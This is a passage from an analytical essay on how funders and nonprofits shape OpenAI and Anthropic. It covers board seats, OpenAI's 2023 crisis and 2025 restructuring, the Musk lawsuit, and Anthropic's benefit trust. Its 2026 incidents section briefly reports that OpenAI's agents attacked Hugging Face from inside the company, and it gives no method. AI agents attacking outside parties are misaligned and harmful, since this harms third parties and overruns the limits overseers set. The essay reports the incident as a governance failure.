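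Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress. He also argued that OpenAI would have needed to replace only $30 million, not the $1 billion it later got from Microsoft. He added that its founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion, which it should have been able to draw on.

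That last point is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI has since said that the nonprofit received only about $130.5 million in donations. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied nearly a quarter of the total, and the founders clearly did not pay everything they had pledged. Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have found money somewhere. But looking for investors earlier could have sped OpenAI up by bringing in commercial money sooner, or slowed it down if it had less to show them. Neither side has offered evidence that settles which would have happened.

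### Endorsement and independence

Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI may have mattered more than its money. One supporter of the grant thinks that employees who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns sped up AI by between six months and three years, far more than the money did. He doubts that the grant was responsible for most of those people joining or staying at OpenAI. But if it led even a few very good researchers to see OpenAI as a responsible place to work, it could have affected AI progress more than $30 million of computing did.

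Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised as much money without him, perhaps at a better price, but they did not want investors who cared mostly about profit to shape their early strategy. He concedes that backers known for their concern about safety may have helped the company recruit. Another potential investor declined partly to avoid signalling approval. Tallinn also hesitated over this and discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky before investing. He has tried to imagine a world in which he refused, and he does not think it would obviously have been better.

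An investor may also find it awkward to criticise the company. A critic suggested to Tallinn that investors should publish their specific worries before investing. Engineers considering joining could then see what to watch for, and the founders would find it harder to forget their promises. This would take very little effort. Some founders might reject an investor who insisted on it, and the investor would learn something useful from the rejection.

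Open Philanthropy let OpenAI's staff review its explanation of the grant before publication. Readers could not know whether it had left anything out to keep its new partner happy, although such reviews are a normal courtesy and help catch mistakes, and the published page did mention past disagreements. Tallinn has kept more distance, owning shares in Anthropic while the institute he co-founded called for a pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025. His example shows that an investor without a seat can campaign against a company's plans, at least if he is rich enough not to need its goodwill.

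### Evidence that the companies changed

Nobody has published an example of a decision that OpenAI made differently because of Karnofsky. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. A forum commenter remembers Ajeya Cotra saying that the seat had led to good changes, which she could not describe because of confidentiality agreements. Karnofsky said in a podcast interview that the point of the seat had been to take part in early decisions at a crucial time, and that OpenAI had set some important precedents. Moskovitz, Cotra and Karnofsky all had ties to Open Philanthropy.

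During those years, OpenAI did adopt policies that a safety-minded director would have liked. In its April 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that was close to building human-level AI. But Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and could have argued for such a promise. Outsiders don't know what Karnofsky said about it, or what he thought of the for-profit company that OpenAI created while he was on the board.

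The departure of Anthropic's founders is evidence against a large effect. After Karnofsky had been on OpenAI's board for more than three years, some of the people there who were closest to him still thought the company neglected safety, and they left. He may, however, have prevented something worse.

Supporters of the grant later cited the computing power that OpenAI promised Jan Leike's safety team in 2023, but Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier. The promise was also limited to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured and included none of what it would add later. If OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2-fold each year, as one critic assumed from the trend in training runs, the promised amount would be about 0.06% of the total after four years.

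Anthropic's record is somewhat better, though equally hard to trace to an investor. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. In 2026 it held back its Mythos model, which Tallinn called the first serious exception to the rule that companies do not restrain themselves. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in that decision, he said not directly. The founders started Anthropic because they worried about safety, so they may well have waited without encouragement from shareholders.

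Some secrecy is unavoidable, because directors would hear much less if their colleagues expected to read about it. But secrecy also lets a funder claim benefits that nobody can check, and it hides failures from other funders considering buying a seat. Before paying, a funder could negotiate the right to publish a short account after, say, three years. The account could leave out technical secrets and still list which safety questions the funder's director raised, how the director voted and what the company then did.

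## When a nonprofit controls an AI company

Holden Karnofsky had one vote on OpenAI's board, and Jaan Tallinn's shares give him very little say at Anthropic. A nonprofit that controls an AI company has much more power, because it can appoint and remove the company's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Depending on the company's legal documents, it may also be able to block the release of a model and hold the directors to a purpose other than profit.

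OpenAI and Anthropic both give some of this power to a body outside the ordinary shareholders. The founders built this into their own organisations, and no philanthropy bought it. Both companies are now worth too much for any outside funder to buy control of them.

### From a research charity to a company with investors

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that did its own research. It received roughly $130 million in donations, which was not enough to buy the computing power its founders thought they needed.

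In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary and kept control of it. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested and got a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI.

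Most of the staff and activity then moved to the subsidiary. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. The nonprofit's directors could still fire the head of the company, but they had hardly any employees or money of their own.

### The five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They needed no one else's consent, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote and heard the news only shortly before the public did.

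Many employees held equity in the subsidiary and were about to sell some of it in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman.

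An employee who left alone would have given up a good job while OpenAI carried on, but if nearly everybody left, there would have been little reason to stay. The staff were therefore in an assurance game much like the one AI companies face over longer testing. The letter solved this problem by showing each employee how many colleagues were ready to move.

The directors could have refused to give in. According to the letter, they had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and would have employed most of the people who built them, so the same work would have continued inside a company that no nonprofit controlled. On 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. Of the four who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

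OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman, but it could not oblige staff to keep working or investors to keep paying. It also used that power badly, with no convincing public explanation and two interim chief executives in three days. A law firm that reviewed the episode found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

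A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff by publishing its evidence on the first day, but it would still have needed someone to pay for the next model. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, points out that the nonprofit's own employees had moved to the for-profit, so few people still had a reason to side with the nonprofit.

### The recapitalisation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company and become a minority shareholder that made grants. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, to accept the plan. Both can go to court to protect a charity's assets. After months of negotiation and public criticism, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and completed a different deal on 28 October 2025.

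The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

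OpenAI's caps on investors' returns disappeared. Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. If the old caps had allowed investors and staff to take $1 trillion in total, for example, the nonprofit would have received everything above that amount.

| Total that OpenAI pays to its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
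|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion is hypothetical, and the last column leaves out the warrant and any new shares. But the new terms clearly give the nonprofit more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and much less if AGI makes it richer than any company in history, which is the case the founders designed the caps for. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now run until 2032 and no longer end when OpenAI builds AGI.

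Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the 2024 plan, thinks the result is much better than that plan but much worse than what OpenAI promised in 2015. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, compares it with the nonprofit's actual position beforehand. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) stresses that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is a fair point, since the profit caps would have paid the nonprofit only after OpenAI had made very large profits, and so would not have funded any safety work in 2026.

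### What the Foundation can do now

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights that only the Foundation holds, not from its 26% of the ordinary shares, so investors could buy most of the company without being able to choose its board.

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 as an advisory body that included Altman (OpenAI, 2024), but he left a few months later. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the committee can require the company to take precautions and can halt a release that would otherwise be allowed.

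The agreements also require the company's directors to put the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity ahead of shareholders' profits when they decide questions of safety or security. The attorneys general can meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight, and the attorneys general can sue if it breaks the terms. Shareholders can also sue, under the same 2% rule that applies at other public benefit corporations.

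Nearly all the people who hold these powers for the Foundation also sit on the company's board. At the time of the deal, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director not on the company's board. California required a second such director within a year. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since tested AI models for the US government. Both men may attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

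All of the Foundation's eleven directors except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to replace the company's directors, so at least four people would have to vote against a board they sit on. The safety committee is more independent. If its other three members from late 2025 are still there, Kolter and Christiano need only one of them for a majority.

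### The critics' case and the Foundation's

OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards is needed to avoid fragmented governance. Directors who sit on both boards hear about problems early and can act on them without negotiating with another body. In 2023 the directors and the managers distrusted each other, and OpenAI nearly collapsed. The Foundation also presents Christiano's appointment as proof that it wants people who will challenge the company. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

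The critics reply in *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI did the minimum. It appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over its safety record. Two months earlier it had appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

They also describe business dealings that could compromise the directors. About two months after the deal with the attorneys general, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo, who was on the safety committee in late 2025, all held shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the financial regulator to look into Altman's dealings. None of this proves that a director put private interests first, but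 directors who have to weigh OpenAI's profits against its mission sometimes have private interests at stake too.

The critics' best argument may be that the safety committee has too little time and staff. In late 2025 it had four part-time directors and no permanent staff to check the work of a company with thousands of employees. Whitmer has urged the Foundation to hire people who answer only to the committee. Without them, the committee mostly learns what OpenAI's managers choose to tell it. This would be a problem even if the two boards had no members in common.

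### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The committee had several occasions to act in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

The attack shows that a veto over releases is not enough, because the agents did their damage from inside OpenAI and no release decision could have prevented it. The committee would have had to use its wider authority over safety practices, for example by asking months earlier how the company isolated its agents. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, shortly before the attack.

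The pauses and the shelved model alone are weak evidence of nonprofit control. OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to be careful after the attack, including an investigation by California's attorney general. A chief executive's choice to hold back a model does not show that the Foundation could have forced him to. An order that the committee issued over managers' objections would be much better evidence. A veto can also work without an order, because managers may drop a release they expect the committee to block. Outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish this from ordinary caution.

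### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. He later sued, arguing that Altman and others had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May.

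Fortune notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip that question if they found that the claims were filed after the three-year time limit. The case therefore did not establish whether OpenAI's conversion was lawful.

The next day, Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately. According to Mondaq's legal review *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the court had not ruled on that request as of October 2026, and Musk had not yet filed the appeal. The rest of the case concerns competition law. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. OpenAI has countersued Musk for unfair competition, and the court has appointed a mediator.

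Musk's case shows the risk to donors of relying on a recipient's founding promises. He could afford the best lawyers and still got no answer on the main question, partly because OpenAI changed gradually, which made it hard to say when it had broken a promise. This is another reason for funders to put their conditions in the grant agreement. The attorneys general were in a stronger position because OpenAI wanted them not to object to its plans, so they could ask for conditions before the change took place.

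### A very large and very new funder

The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. Its tax filing lists $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion at the end of that year, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The shares are probably worth much more now. Pathways AI put the stake at $180 billion when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. This implies that the Foundation's share had fallen to about 21%, presumably because OpenAI had issued new shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of late 2026, 21% would be worth about $260 billion. According to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, OpenAI had earlier aimed for $1.4 trillion, which would make the stake worth over $30 billion more.

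In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation had paid out several hundred million dollars of this by December. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion. A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out around $8 billion a year, but this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not a private foundation.

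It has three programmes:

| Programme | Head | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | Jacob Trefethen, formerly of Coefficient Giving | Alzheimer's research, public health data, diseases that kill many people |
| AI resilience | Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI | Safer models, protection for young users, defence against biological threats |
| Civil society and philanthropy | Anna Makanju, a former vice president of OpenAI | Helping communities use AI |

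The Foundation was still looking for an executive director in mid-2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. Without one, it had to build its programmes under a part-time board that also supervised one of the world's most valuable companies.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants before 2026 were small and mostly had little to do with AI safety. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including, according to Observer, $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. In late 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits.

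These sums may matter less than the Foundation's control of the company. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on whether OpenAI's wealth goes to charity, but that it is equally important whether its products serve humanity. Chan Loui and her interviewer made a similar point in 2024 while discussing a fair price for the nonprofit's control. Other funders already struggle to spend billions well on AI safety, and none of them can decide what OpenAI releases.

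### Guarding a company while owning part of it

The Foundation funds its grants from its OpenAI shares, which gives it a reason to want OpenAI to grow. Suppose the safety committee is considering a three-month delay that would reduce OpenAI's value by 2%. The Foundation's shares, valued at $140.2 billion in the tax filing, would lose $2.8 billion, nearly three times the Foundation's pledge for 2026.

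At $5,000 per life saved, a figure typical of the best malaria charities, the money given up by delaying could have saved 560,000 lives. The delay would still save more lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about one in 14,000. The Foundation would probably save fewer lives per dollar than a malaria charity, which strengthens the case for delay.

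So even a director who counts the lost grants should often choose caution if the danger is at all plausible. The conflict of interest lies more in how directors judge the danger. They can see a fall in the share price the next morning, but they can't see an accident that a delay prevented. The warrant makes this worse because it pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold.

Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide on safety. That rule does not fully solve the problem, because a director could see the Foundation's grants as part of how AGI benefits humanity. The Foundation could reduce it further by gradually selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. Because its right to appoint directors does not come from its ordinary shares, it could apparently sell most of them and remain in control.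 It would give up some of the growth, but its grants would no longer depend on OpenAI's success. Large sales will be much easier if OpenAI goes public.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by separating control from ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, owns one special share that carries votes but no right to profits. The trustees choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees but left to work for the US government. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five members with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports the most recent appointment, from October 2026.

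Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the company's chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But it elects and removes a majority of the board's directors, who could dismiss him. The trust also cannot directly veto a model, so it would have to rely on those directors to stop a release.

Anthropic changed how its directors are chosen when it went public in November 2026. Before then, the trust elected four of the seven directors, though one of those four seats was empty in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that the chief executive could break a tie. Under the new arrangement in the listing documents, as described in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust alone elects three directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the seven founders control 50.1% of those votes.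 The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are likely to control the committee.

The trust can therefore count on three votes out of seven. If it wanted to replace Dario Amodei and the founders disagreed, the deciding vote would belong to a director whom both sides had accepted. This protects Anthropic from trustees who act rashly, as many people think OpenAI's directors did in 2023. It also gives the trust considerably less control than electing a "majority" of the board suggests.

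| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | All of them | Three alone, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | Only through the directors it elects |
| Financial interest | 26% of the shares in October 2025, plus a warrant | None |
| Links to the company | Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board | Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company |
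| Public scrutiny | A published agreement with California's attorney general | The trust agreement is not public |

It is unclear how easily shareholders could change the trust. The company's pre-listing certificate required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders, to turn the special share into an ordinary one. But in 2023 Anthropic said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The exact rules are in the trust agreement. Such a change would be much easier if the founders' 50.1% of votes counted towards the required majorities, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

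Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive. The trustees would then face some of the problems that OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Anthropic's employees own a lot of stock, and rivals would gladly hire them. The trustees own no stock that could sway their decisions, but they also have nothing to offer an employee who is thinking of leaving.
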